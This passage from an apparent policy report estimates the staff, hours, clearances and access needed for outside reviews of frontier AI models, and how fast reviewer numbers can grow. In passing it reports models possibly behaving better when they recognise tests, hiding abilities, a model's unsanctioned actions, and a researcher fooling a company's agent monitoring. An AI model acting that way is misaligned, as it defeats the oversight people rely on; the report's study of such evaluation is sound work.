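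It is harder to check whether a model recognises that it is being tested. METR's main disagreement with Anthropic about Opus 4.6 was that the model might have behaved well because it recognised the tests as artificial. Reviewers can look for signs of recognition in the model's reasoning, or make the tests more realistic and compare the results. But a model can recognise a test without writing this in its reasoning, so even several weeks of work may not settle the question.

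A serious finding adds work that nobody can plan for. AISI published its report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions on August 4, 2026. More than eleven weeks later, on October 23, Anthropic published its own analysis of the nine runs, together with an independent report. If reviewers found something similar just before a release, they would have to ask for a delay or publish before they understood it.

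### Studies with people

The slowest way to test a model is to measure whether it helps people do something dangerous. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 153 novices to work in a real laboratory with or without AI models. They attempted tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Those without AI could still use the internet.

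The AI models made no statistically significant difference. About 5% of the people who had access to them completed the core tasks, compared with about 7% of the others. But so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could have detected only a large effect. The share in the AI group would have had to reach roughly 17% for the difference to be significant. The AI group also did slightly better on most of the individual tasks, so a modest benefit remains possible.

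The laboratory work took place in the summer of 2025, and the results appeared in February 2026, when METR was already reviewing Claude Opus 4.6. The trial is good evidence about mid-2025 models, but it can't show that a later model would be equally unhelpful.

A trial like this might take ten staff twelve weeks, or 4,800 hours. That figure is an assumption, but even half of it would be nearly as many hours as a standard review of all risks combined. Reviewers can't repeat such a trial for each model. They can more easily ask experts to rate a model's answers, or run a short exercise like Anthropic's with five biologists. These methods take days, but they measure how good the advice looks more than whether a novice could use it in a laboratory.

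### Why more reviewers do not always make a review faster

Several people can split up the transcripts, so doubling the team roughly halves the reading time. Other parts of a review have to happen in order. A tester has to see why a model failed before trying a better prompt, and the company has to answer one question before a reviewer can ask the next.

Long test runs also set a minimum on how long a review takes. A model that writes 50 tokens a second needs about 28 hours to write five million. Reviewers can run 40 attempts at once, but adding people does not speed up a single attempt, because each step of an attack depends on the last. Three successive rounds of elicitation would take most of a week even if reviewers worked around the clock.

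Suppose a review needs *s* weeks of steps that nobody can speed up and *p* hours of work that people can share. With *n* full-time reviewers, it takes

*T* = *s* + *p*/(40 × *n*) weeks.

For a standard review, *p* is the roughly 1,900 hours of work that remain once the model arrives, since reviewers can build most of the tests beforehand. A reasonable guess for *s* is three weeks: one for successive rounds of long runs, one for the company's answers, and one for the company to check the draft for secrets and factual errors. Ten reviewers would then need almost eight weeks, 20 would need a little over five, and no number of reviewers could finish in less than three.

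To finish a standard review in the EU code's example of 20 business days, a developer's outside evaluators would need about 47 full-time people in total, more than the estimated 40 full-time reviewers at AISI. The 30 days in the US executive order would be almost as tight. Evaluators who get only a few days therefore have to leave out parts of the review, however many staff they have.

Reviews of documents can also fall behind model releases. On May 8, 2026, METR published its review of the automated research section in Anthropic's February report. It concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk, which covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models. Anthropic had announced the more capable Mythos Preview a month earlier, on April 7. The review could still influence the next risk report, but it came too late to affect the decision to release Opus 4.6.

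### Three worked totals

The totals cover three depths of review. In a narrow check, an experienced team runs an existing test for one risk on a new model. A standard pre-release review covers hacking, biology and chemistry, misaligned behaviour and safeguards, and includes reading the company's safety case. A full audit adds interviews and access to internal records and unreleased models, and roughly matches Brundage and colleagues' second assurance level.

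Each entry gives the number of people, the weeks each of them works, and the resulting hours.

| Part of the review | Narrow check | Standard review | Full audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting up access | 1 × ½ = 20 | 2 × 1 = 80 | 3 × 2 = 240 |
| Building and adapting tests | 1 × 1 = 40 | 6 × 4 = 960 | 8 × 6 = 1,920 |
| Elicitation | 1 × 1 = 40 | 4 × 2 = 320 | 6 × 4 = 960 |
| Running the tests | 1 × 1 = 40 | 3 × 2 = 240 | 4 × 4 = 640 |
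| Reading transcripts | 1 × 1 = 40 | 4 × 2 = 320 | 6 × 4 = 960 |
| Checking for cheating and test awareness | 1 × ½ = 20 | 2 × 2 = 160 | 4 × 4 = 640 |
| Studies with people | none | 4 × 1 = 160 | 6 × 4 = 960 |
| Reading the company's evidence | 1 × ½ = 20 | 3 × 3 = 360 | 6 × 11 = 2,640 |
| Writing and disclosure | 1 × 1 = 40 | 3 × 2 = 240 | 5 × 4 = 800 |
| Total hours | 260 | 2,840 | 9,760 |

The figures for reading the company's evidence are the best supported. The standard review's three people match METR's October review, which had three authors, and its three weeks match METR's work on Opus 4.6. The full audit uses six people, the number of METR staff who Akinai reported had received near-employee access at Anthropic in October, and eleven weeks, the length of METR's earlier project there.

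The standard review's figure for tests is based on the assumption that three people need eight weeks to build a set of tests for one area. Four areas then take 3,840 hours, and if each set lasts for four models, one review's share is 960 hours. The full audit's share is twice as large because it covers more risks and internal uses of the models. The remaining figures are assumptions about what a competent team could do without much waste.

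Disclosing a security flaw can take reviewers more work than a final edit of their report. They have to explain the flaw to someone who can fix it, wait for the repair and ideally test again. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks inside OpenAI looking for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI says it has patched the weaknesses affecting its live systems, but METR has not verified this.

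An estimate of 260 hours for the narrow check seems realistic. Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's safeguards, and a check also includes preparation, analysis and writing. The check would take two people a little over three weeks.

METR's 1,100 hours on automated research provide a rough check on the estimate for the full audit. Anthropic's August report covers three risks: automated research, misalignment, and chemical and biological weapons. At 1,100 hours each, they would take 3,300 hours, close to the 3,440 the table allows for reading the company's evidence and writing. This supports the estimate only weakly, because the other two risks might be easier or harder to check.

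It is also unclear what a full audit should include. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems might try to escape human control, and that companies do not make standard claims about this that outsiders can cleanly verify. Auditors could spend 20,000 hours and still disagree about what the evidence means. The estimate of almost 10,000 hours is of how much work a thorough team could usefully do with present methods, not how much would prove a model safe.

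An audit can cover several models, so it takes fewer reviewer-hours per model than it first appears to. METR's pilot *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the internal use of AI agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment drew on six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and confidential information from the companies, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One METR researcher also worked inside Anthropic for weeks and disabled or fooled its monitoring with modest effort, though full monitoring of the researcher's notes would have exposed the attempt almost immediately.

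For misalignment, METR considers periodic assessments of a company more promising than a separate assessment of each model at release. If a full audit covered four models, the time per model would fall to about 2,400 reviewer-hours, less than a standard review takes. But each new model would still need enough testing to show that the audit's conclusions applied to it.

### Which assumptions matter most

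The lifetime of a test set affects the hours in a standard review more than any other input. If every test set became useless after one model, the review would include all 3,840 hours of building, and the total would rise from 2,840 hours to 5,720. If the sets lasted for eight models, the total would fall to 2,360. Doubling the time for reading transcripts would add 320 hours, and doubling the time for setting up access would add 80.

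The number of risk areas matters almost as much. Building tests, eliciting capabilities, running the tests, reading transcripts and checking for cheating together take 2,000 hours, or 500 for each of the four areas. A reviewer who could show that two areas had not changed since the last model would save about 1,000 hours. In the full audit, the length of the stay inside the company matters most, since each additional week for six people adds 240 hours.

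Hacking tests probably become outdated faster than they used to. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, then cut the estimate to 4.7 months the following February. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend, though it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump. By May, models had completed both of AISI's cyber ranges. AISI now plans harder ranges, with defenders who watch the network and respond to attacks in real time, and these will presumably take longer to build.

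## How fast the number of reviewers can grow

The reviewer pool grows when more people join it than leave it. If *R* people review models this year, a share *l* of them leave, and the pool trains *q* newcomers per existing reviewer, next year's pool is

*R* × (1 − *l* + *q*).

If 15% of reviewers leave each year and every three reviewers train one newcomer a year, the pool grows by 18% a year and doubles in about four years. If every two reviewers trained one newcomer, the pool would grow by 35% a year and double in a little over two years. If every three reviewers trained one newcomer but a quarter of the pool left each year, it would grow by 8% a year and take almost nine years to double.

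The field has roughly 320 people, based on the earlier estimates for private evaluators and the British and American institutes. At the example's rates, it would need about 107 new reviewers a year, including 48 to replace people who leave.

In the formula, the number of newcomers depends on the number of existing reviewers, who have to select, supervise and correct them, which takes time away from reviews. Suppose a team of 100 loses 15 people and gains 33 newcomers at the start of a year. If a newcomer does half as much useful work as an experienced reviewer and takes up a fifth of a colleague's time, the team does the work of about 95 experienced reviewers that year. A team that starts hiring quickly can therefore complete fewer reviews at first.

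### How AISI grew

AISI has the best-documented growth of any reviewing organisation. When Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, arrived in June 2023 to lead the taskforce that became AISI, the department that housed it employed one AI researcher, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). A ministerial answer, probably from that autumn, put the number at 14 (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). Hogarth (2024), in *AI Safety Institute*, reported 23 technical researchers in February 2024 and a target of 50 to 60 by the end of the year.

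| Date | Technical staff | All staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | unknown |
| Autumn 2023 | 14 | unknown |
| February 2024 | 23 | unknown |
| May 2024 | over 30 | unknown |
| December 2024 | unknown | over 150 |
| August 2025 | about 90 | about 250 |
| June 2026 | over 100 | about 200 |

The December 2024 figure comes from *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024), an article by a German member of the European Parliament. The August 2025 figures are AISI's own, reported in Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

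Between May 2024 and August 2025, AISI's technical staff tripled, a growth rate of about 140% a year. If growth was steady, AISI had about 50 technical staff at the end of 2024, so it probably came close to its target.

Growth has probably slowed a lot since then. A rise from 90 to just over 100 in ten months amounts to 13% a year. Even if "over 100" means 120, the rate was about 40%, which is still far below the earlier pace. Total staff seem to have fallen by about 50, though the two counts may have treated secondees or contractors differently.

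The AI Security Institute's job board also suggests slower growth. In October 2026, its *Current openings* page listed eight vacancies, at least four of which only invited expressions of interest. However, one such notice can lead to several hires, and the extra £120 million that the Treasury announced that month could pay for another expansion.

### What made the fast growth possible

AISI started with the prime minister's support and £100 million. Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), its first progress report, describes a "start-up inside government" whose director, Ollie Ilott, had just run the prime minister's domestic private office. Leading AI companies had already promised the team deep access to their models. Within 11 weeks it had recruited researchers with experience at DeepMind, Microsoft and Redwood Research.

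AISI also had more freedom than most public bodies over whom it hired and how. It can consider nearly all nationalities for many technical roles. Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, told GovInsider in *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that AISI had piloted "Class Approvals", which speed up hiring but keep the usual standards for interviews and oversight. He thinks practices such as name-blind recruitment and standardised panels can make it harder to spot unusual technical talent.

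Another reason for the high growth rates is that AISI began with almost nobody. Going from one researcher to 14 is a 1,300% increase, but it adds only 13 people. In absolute numbers, AISI grew fastest between May 2024 and August 2025, when it added technical staff at a rate of about 48 a year. An organisation that kept adding 48 people a year would grow by 48% when it had 100 staff and by 24% when it had 200.

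The whole pool also grew less than AISI's growth suggests, because many of AISI's recruits were already experts. Geoffrey Irving, for instance, led a safety team at Google DeepMind before he joined. Hiring him did add to the pool of external reviewers, because he moved from a company into government. Hiring from Redwood Research or a similar non-profit may have added nothing. The number of external reviewers also stayed the same when at least two people moved from the EU AI Office to AISI in 2025, and when Friederike Grosse-Holz moved the other way before that.

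Some early recruits stayed only briefly. David Krueger, an academic who helped set up the taskforce, returned to his university work after six months. Rumman Chowdhury, whom AISI had announced as a research director in October 2023, had agreed by February 2024 to collaborate in other ways instead. Academics on short stays can be very useful to an organisation with few staff, but it has to keep replacing them.

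### Growth at the EU AI Office and METR

The EU AI Office has grown steadily, but less than its supporters wanted. Voss counted about 85 staff in December 2024, including about 30 working on implementing the AI Act. By autumn 2025 the total had passed 125, and the office planned to recruit another 35 people by the end of the year. In mid-2026 Virkkunen put the total at only "more than 140", so the office either missed its target or lost people while it was hiring.

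The staff working on the AI Act grew faster than the office as a whole. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported in summer 2026 that the two responsible units had 71 people. If this count covers the same work as Voss's figure of 30, the staff grew by roughly 70% a year. Voss had called for these units to have over 200 people by the end of 2025. The Commission expects to add about 40 posts across the two units during 2027, which would increase their staff by 56% if it filled them all and nobody left. One of the units handles regulation and compliance, so many of the new staff will not test models.

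No comparable series exists for METR. In 2023, when it was called ARC Evals, it was already established enough to be one of the British taskforce's first partners. Brundage and colleagues put its staff at 21 to 50, a range too wide to show how fast it has grown since then. Private evaluators can expand quickly, as SecureBio's AI team did when it tripled in 2025, but that team probably also started small.

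### Pay and recruitment rules

Governments pay reviewers well for the public sector but much less than AI companies, where technical staff can easily earn seven figures. In 2023, Computer Weekly quoted the taskforce's second progress report: "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission."

| Employer | Pay | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, technical posts | £65,000 to £145,000 | potentially any nationality |
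| AISI, team leads | £125,000 to £135,000 | mainly UK, Irish, Commonwealth and some European nationals, without visa sponsorship |
| CAISSI | up to $195,200 on the ordinary federal scale | US citizens |
| EU AI Office | $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed | EU citizens |

AISI can offer these salaries only by adding a large technical allowance to civil-service pay. *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 AI Security Institute job advertisement, lists a base salary of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395 at the highest level. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base salary. Salary and allowance total £145,000, or about $193,000, which is almost exactly the American ceiling, so AISI's advantage over CAISI probably comes more from its budget and its freedom to hire foreigners than from pay.

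Hiring is more restricted for some posts. In summer 2026, the AI Security Institute advertised for people to run research teams (*Workstream Lead*). It offers no visa sponsorship for the role, expects new entrants to start at the bottom of the pay band, and requires security clearance. The role also calls for experience of leading technical research and mentoring junior staff. People with that background are scarce, and a team can't take on many newcomers without someone to lead them.

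The ordinary US federal pay scale has a maximum salary of $195,200 in Washington at 2025 rates, paid at the top step of its highest grade, GS-15. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimates that CAISI would have to pay senior researchers and team leads more than this to compete with industry. CAISI could do so through special authorities for senior scientific staff or posts outside the normal civil-service rules.

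CAISSI has also been able to hire faster than most federal agencies. A recruitment notice from CAISI, as it was then called, used direct-hire authority, which the government grants for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. The agency does not have to rate and rank applicants under this authority, and the usual preference for veterans does not apply. Applicants still needed a year of specialised experience and could not substitute a degree for it.

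A larger budget would help CAISSI more than a higher pay ceiling would. For fiscal year 2027, the administration asked Congress for $27 million, including $16 million for an expansion. IFP puts the full cost of an employee at about $350,000 a year, and adds allowances for overheads, contractors and computing. On those figures, $16 million would pay for about 35 people, which could double CAISSI's technical staff. IFP thinks CAISSI would need at least $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it.

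Pay and procedure both make it hard for the EU to hire. Recruitment takes several months, and according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, some applicants take other jobs while they wait. Only EU citizens can apply, and the EU faces political pressure to balance staff nationalities. Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, told Transformer that few Europeans have the right skills and that many of them prefer to work in the United States or cities such as London and Paris.

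Senior posts have been especially slow to fill. Applications for the AI Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, but that post and the post of safety unit head were still vacant in autumn 2025. By summer 2026 the Commission had appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, as chief scientific adviser. If this is the same post, it took at least nine months to fill and perhaps a year and a half, during which several generations of models appeared.

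The pay gap does not stop governments from hiring good people. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit AISI with bringing top technical talent into government despite its lower salaries, and its technical staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind. Low pay may make it harder to keep staff later, when people who joined out of a sense of mission have children or mortgages, or get tired of the work. Wallich says rigid promotion structures also frustrate staff. Paying experienced reviewers more could therefore help the number of reviewers grow faster by reducing departures, even if it attracted no additional applicants.

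### Turnover and political risk

The American institute shows how vulnerable a young team is to politics. Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that in February 2025 the Trump administration was targeting the institute in mass dismissals of probationary federal employees. Most of its staff were probationary because the institute was new, so dismissing all of them would have effectively closed it.

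The mass dismissal apparently did not happen. Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* reports that the threat to the institute's existence "did not come to fruition", and that the administration later amended its instructions to say it was not directing agencies to fire probationary staff. It is unclear how many people left anyway or decided not to apply.

The faster a team grows, the larger the share of its staff who are new. In the example with 18% annual growth, 28% of reviewers at any time are in their first year. CAISSI's recruitment notice said new hires might have to serve a one-year trial period, after which their employment ends unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". A future administration could again remove many reviewers easily by dismissing those still in their trial period.

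Fixed-term contracts also cause departures. The CAISSI appointment could be extended for up to four years without a new competition. If everyone left after four years and the workforce stayed the same size, the employer would have to replace about a quarter of its staff each year, compared with 15% in the example. Some people would win another post at CAISSI, but others would leave earlier.

CAISSI's leaders have changed even faster than its staff. Stanciuc (2026), in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, reported in July that Chris Fall had resigned, three months after the White House removed his predecessor, Collin Burns. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody had given a reason for Fall's resignation. CAISSI still had no permanent head in November.

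A missing director can indirectly reduce the number of people who can test models, because somebody has to argue for the budget, approve new posts and persuade candidates that the organisation has a future. According to its careers page, none of CAISSI's six teams was hiring on September 30. If 15% of a staff of 45 left in a year and were not replaced, about 38 would remain.

AISI has changed leaders with less disruption. It advertised for a new director in June 2026, with a salary of up to £162,500 and an expected stay of at least three years. By the end of November, de Zoete and Burnikell were signing as its directors (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). A chief research officer leads the institute jointly with the director, which should make the scientific work less dependent on one appointment.

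### Where newcomers learn the work

People usually enter the field through a fellowship, a doctorate, a secondment or an ordinary technical job. Nobody seems to publish how many people become reviewers of frontier models through these routes each year. The number of fellows or graduates is a poor estimate, since many go to AI companies, do general research or work on policy.

Many people want to enter the field. A fellowship at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) drew 3,700 applicants, according to FAS's *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows*. The fellowship trains people in policy, so it will produce few testers, but the number of applicants suggests that interest in AI safety far exceeds the available places.

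MATS, one of the better-known AI safety research fellowships, involves work closer to a reviewer's. Its autumn 2026 programme lasts ten weeks and covers subjects including alignment, according to PulseAugur's *AI Security Institute*, a page that collects AI news. That is enough time to learn the main tools and complete a small supervised project, but probably too little to learn how to lead a review, because a fellow might see only one major release. The Astra Fellowship, which Wallich is relaunching at the non-profit Constellation Institute, is meant to help employers find and assess specialists.

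If a programme trained 100 people a year and a fifth of them became external reviewers, it would supply 20 new reviewers a year. The field would need six such programmes to reach the 107 in the example. If employers also had to train each graduate for another year, the number of experienced people free to supervise them would limit growth.

Doctoral programmes are slower but can produce people with deeper skills. By the earlier estimate, about 40 university groups do work that resembles a reviewer's. If each group produced one PhD graduate a year and a quarter of those graduates became reviewers, the pool would gain about ten people a year. A university that expanded its programme now would not produce additional reviewers until about 2030.

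Secondments can bring in experienced people within weeks. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, joined the British taskforce on secondment in 2023 to help develop tests of AI's social effects. Britain and Canada agreed in 2024 to allow secondments between their institutes. CAISSI can borrow staff from other agencies and institutions, and can host researchers through a national associateship programme, which takes applications in February and August. A secondment from a university or a security agency enlarges the pool of reviewers, at least while it lasts. Moving staff between reviewing organisations can spread skills that only one institute has, but it doesn't add reviewers.

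A training course that Wallich developed with a colleague at AISI reached over 400 civil servants. They may now make better use of a review's findings, but few of them could carry out a review.

### Whether people leaving AI companies could fill the gap

AI companies employ most of the people who could start reviewing frontier models immediately. The American think tank CNAS (2025) wrote that expertise in advanced AI "remains concentrated in a handful of companies". In autumn 2026, some critics of those companies called on safety-minded staff to leave. If many did, the pool of external and government reviewers could in principle grow much faster than existing reviewers could train newcomers.

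Former company staff would be particularly valuable as team leaders. They know how developers train and test models, so they know which records to ask for and where an internal test might be weak. Each leader could also supervise several newcomers, which would raise *q* in later years.

But most of those who leave will not become reviewers. Suppose 200 technical staff resigned, half wanted to review models, and half of those had suitable skills and would accept the lower pay. The field would gain 50 people, or about 16% of its present size. That is slightly less than one year's growth in the example, and it would happen only once unless people kept leaving at the same rate.

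Somebody would also have to employ them. At IFP's cost of $350,000 each, 50 people would cost $17.5 million a year, more than CAISSI's entire funding for 2026. CAISSI is not hiring and AISI is advertising only a few posts, so most of the jobs would have to come from non-profit and commercial evaluators. A philanthropist hoping to enlarge the pool quickly might do best to promise these evaluators several years of salaries in advance, because few people will give up a well-paid job for a post that may disappear.

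Some new reviewers would have to wait longer while they sold their shares and completed a cooling-off period, but they could build tests or train colleagues in the meantime.

Departures also weaken safety work inside the companies. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Mythos 5.1 itself, and reviewers depend on company staff to answer their questions honestly and in detail. If the most careful staff left to become external reviewers, their new colleagues could lose their best sources of information. Leaving makes the most sense where a company already ignores its safety staff, since they can achieve little by staying.

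### An estimate of growth over the next year

These records allow a rough estimate of how much each group's number of full-time reviewers could change in the next year. In the central estimate, AISI keeps growing at its recent rate of 13%, CAISI shrinks by 15% because it is not hiring, and the EU fills all its new posts. The growth rates for other governments (20%) and private evaluators (25%) are assumptions.

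In the low estimate, AISI stays the same size, CAISI loses a quarter of its reviewers, the EU fills half its posts, and private evaluators grow by 10%. In the high estimate, AISI grows by 40%, CAISI doubles with money from Congress, and private evaluators grow by 60%.

| Group | Full-time reviewers now | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | 40 | 0 | +5 | +16 |
| CAISSI | 12 | −3 | −2 | +12 |
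| EU AI Office | 12 | +3 | +7 | +7 |
| Other governments | 10 | 0 | +2 | +5 |
| Private and non-profit evaluators | 63 | +6 | +16 | +38 |
| Academic groups | 8 | 0 | 0 | +2 |
| Total | 145 | +6 | +28 | +80 |

The central estimate is that the pool of reviewers grows about 19% a year, which would double it in about four years. The low estimate is 4%, which would double it in 17 years. The high estimate is 55%, which would double it in just over a year and a half, but nearly every employer would have to expand quickly at once while competing for many of the same people.

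Private evaluators account for more than half of the increase in the central estimate, and their growth rate is the least certain. If they grew by 10% a year instead of 25% and everything else stayed the same, the whole pool would grow by about 12% a year and take six years to double.

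## Security clearance and access to the models

A reviewer with the necessary skills can still be unable to start work. Some tests involve classified information, which only people with a security clearance may see. For most other tests, reviewers need access that only the developer can give them.

### Clearance levels and waiting times

A clearance is a government's decision, after a background investigation, that a person may see classified information. The American levels are Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. Intelligence agencies usually also require separate approvals for particular kinds of intelligence, and often a polygraph test. Britain's most common levels are the Counter Terrorist Check, the Security Check and Developed Vetting. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting* (2023) describes Developed Vetting as the most complex of the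 three and says it gives access to the most sensitive material.

An American clearance requires US citizenship. An agency with a compelling reason can give a foreigner limited access, but only to information the United States would share with that person's country. Britain has no single nationality rule, though employers can reserve posts for certain nationalities, as AISI does for its team leads. Applicants normally need about five years' residence in the UK for a Security Check and ten for Developed Vetting. A Brazilian virologist who moved to London last year could join AISI, but probably couldn't see its most secret material for a long time.

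In the last quarter of 2025, contractors waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret one, according to official figures in ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) that exclude the slowest 10% of cases. Anthropic went from announcing Mythos Preview to releasing Mythos 5.1, two generations later, in less than five months, which is shorter than either wait.

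The UK aims to complete 85% of Developed Vetting cases within 95 days and 85% of the two lower checks within 25, but the NAO found that only 7% of Developed Vetting cases were completed within 95 days in April 2022. More recent figures cover single employers. The Home Office's *How long will it take to process my security clearance application* reports that 75% of its cases take up to 38 calendar days, but doesn't separate the levels. An employer may also add its own stage. *Developed Vetting (DV) Clearance Applications* (2024), from Britain's nuclear regulator, the ONR, gives a Developed Vetting target of a further 95 days for the regulator's part, which would bring the total to 190 days.

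Governments can shorten the wait for people they consider important. British departments could request faster processing for up to 3% of their cases, which would be about 540 Developed Vetting cases a year across the government. AISI would need only a small fraction of those. In Australia, the highest clearance took a median of 184 days over the past year, but priority cases took 84, according to the vetting agency AGSVA (2026).

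A new employee who waits 227 days for a clearance cannot do classified work for 62% of their first year. They can build unclassified tests in the meantime, so the delay matters most where nearly all the work is classified.

Cleared reviewers also give up some freedom to publish. They may not disclose classified tests, results or thresholds, and Americans with access to the most sensitive intelligence must submit related writing for government review even after they leave. In Britain, an unauthorised disclosure can lead to prosecution under the Official Secrets Act. A reviewer who finds a mistake in a classified test can report it internally, but can't ask outside scientists whether they agree. These restrictions make the work particularly unattractive to academics.

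### Executive Order 14409

The most important use of classification in frontier AI review comes from Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, as published by the White House, gave several agencies 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' hacking ability and a voluntary framework for showing new models to the government.

The agencies also had to set a threshold on the test. A model that reaches it becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that decision after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of the civilian cyber security agency. The agencies may share their assessments with AI developers and researchers "as appropriate", so outsiders might see the results but have no right to them.

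Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". The developer and the government choose these partners together and give them early access so they can strengthen the cyber security of critical infrastructure. The partners are therefore mainly organisations that will use the model for defence, such as power companies or banks, and an evaluator might not qualify. The government could also get much less than 30 days.

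The order told the federal personnel office to expand recruitment of cyber security specialists, which could eventually provide more testers, but it came without new money. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the resources for developing the test are unclear. It also warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to identify the risks. Clearances were taking 227 days, so somebody who applied on the day of the order would get one in mid-January 2027. The agencies therefore had to build the test with people who already had clearances.

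In practice, companies may find it hard to refuse. On June 12, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to a licensing system, although the order expressly rules one out. The Anthropic case is good evidence that the government can use other legal means to take a model away from its users. OpenAI's cooperation is weaker evidence, since the company might have agreed anyway.

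The framework is still secret. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see it. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a meeting about the draft on August 4 (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). A non-profit then sued for the text (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

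On October 30, the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, including the seven-page framework. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists three legal exemptions that the government claimed for the framework, one of which covers classified information. Yet in August, Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026) had reported that only the tests and thresholds were classified. If secrecy keeps other reviewers from knowing what the government has tested, they may repeat its work or wrongly assume that it has covered a risk.

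Mingyan Liu's main objection to the order is that the NSA's director both sets the standard and judges models against it. Her article for the Federation of American Scientists proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as assessors between developers and the agencies. The centres already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI companies for money. The agencies would still make the final decision. Liu also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners.

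This would probably be the fastest way to get a second opinion on the classified test. But the centres Liu names work under contract to the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Although they would be independent of the developers, they would be much less independent of the agency whose test they were checking.

### How many reviewers classification excludes

Of the estimated 145 full-time reviewers, 62 work for AISI, the EU or other foreign governments, and could see the NSA's test only if the United States chose to share it. The other 83 include 12 at the US Commerce Department's testing centre and 71 at private evaluators and universities. If half of those 71 are US citizens, about 48 people could apply for a clearance. If a third of the 48 already hold the required clearance, 16 people, or 11% of the pool, could examine the test now. Both shares are guesses, but even if all 48 had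 the clearance, two-thirds of the pool would still lack access.

The 145 do not include the NSA's own testers, so the order could lead to more people testing models for hacking ability while leaving very few who can judge whether the tests are good. The order also applies only to hacking. Biologists, alignment researchers and people who check safety cases can do most of their work without classified information, and AISI publishes many results from its own hacking tests.

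There are good reasons to keep parts of a hacking test secret. If the test used unpublished flaws in real software, publishing them would help attackers. Developers could also train their models on any published tasks. The government could avoid both problems and still publish how many tasks the test has, how often it runs them, and how it chose the threshold. This would let uncleared statisticians and engineers check much of the method.

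### What each kind of access allows

Reviewers who don't need a clearance are limited mainly by what the developer will let them use. The table lists the main kinds of access and the conclusions each supports.

| Access | What reviewers can do | What they can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | use the model as a customer would | whether somebody can get harmful help from the released product |
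| Higher usage limits | run long tests many times | how often a behaviour occurs, and whether more computing power raises the score |
| Version without safeguards | ask for dangerous help directly | what the model could do if somebody got past its protections |
| Reasoning text | read what the model wrote before it answered | whether it cheated, or wrote that it was being tested |
| White-box access | study the model's internal activity or retrain a copy | whether it may be hiding an ability or recognising tests silently |
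| Internal documents and interviews | compare the company's claims with its records | whether the safety case is accurate, including for unreleased models |

A reviewer often needs two versions of the same model, the released version and one without safeguards. If the released version refuses to help with a biological weapon, that is evidence that the safeguard works, but reviewers learn little from the refusal about the model's knowledge of biology. They can test that knowledge on the version without safeguards. If they had only that version, they could not judge how well the released version protects the public.

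Reasoning text is useful only if it is complete. Developers often show customers a summary, partly because rivals could train their own models on the full text. A summary can leave out the model's remark that a task looks artificial. Even the full text won't show that a model has recognised a test if the model doesn't write it down.

White-box access helps reviewers check whether a model is hiding an ability or behaving better because it is being tested. They can train a copy of the model briefly on a task it has failed. If its score jumps after very little training, it may have had the ability all along. They can also look for internal activity that appears when the model is being tested, suppress it, and see whether the model behaves worse. White-box access supports a stronger conclusion than other kinds of access, but these methods are still unreliable and can't prove that a model is safe.

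Reviewers can use documents to answer questions that they can't settle by testing, such as whether a company really monitors its internal AI agents. But reviewers who see only documents have to trust that the documents are true. The strongest reviews combine several kinds of access, so reviewers whom a developer gives extensive access of only one kind can still be unable to conclude much.

### Short windows and shared connections

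Time limits reduce what reviewers can do with their access. The testers who complained to Axios in July 2026 that they had days instead of weeks for testing also said that the cap on their shared connection prevented large or thorough tests.

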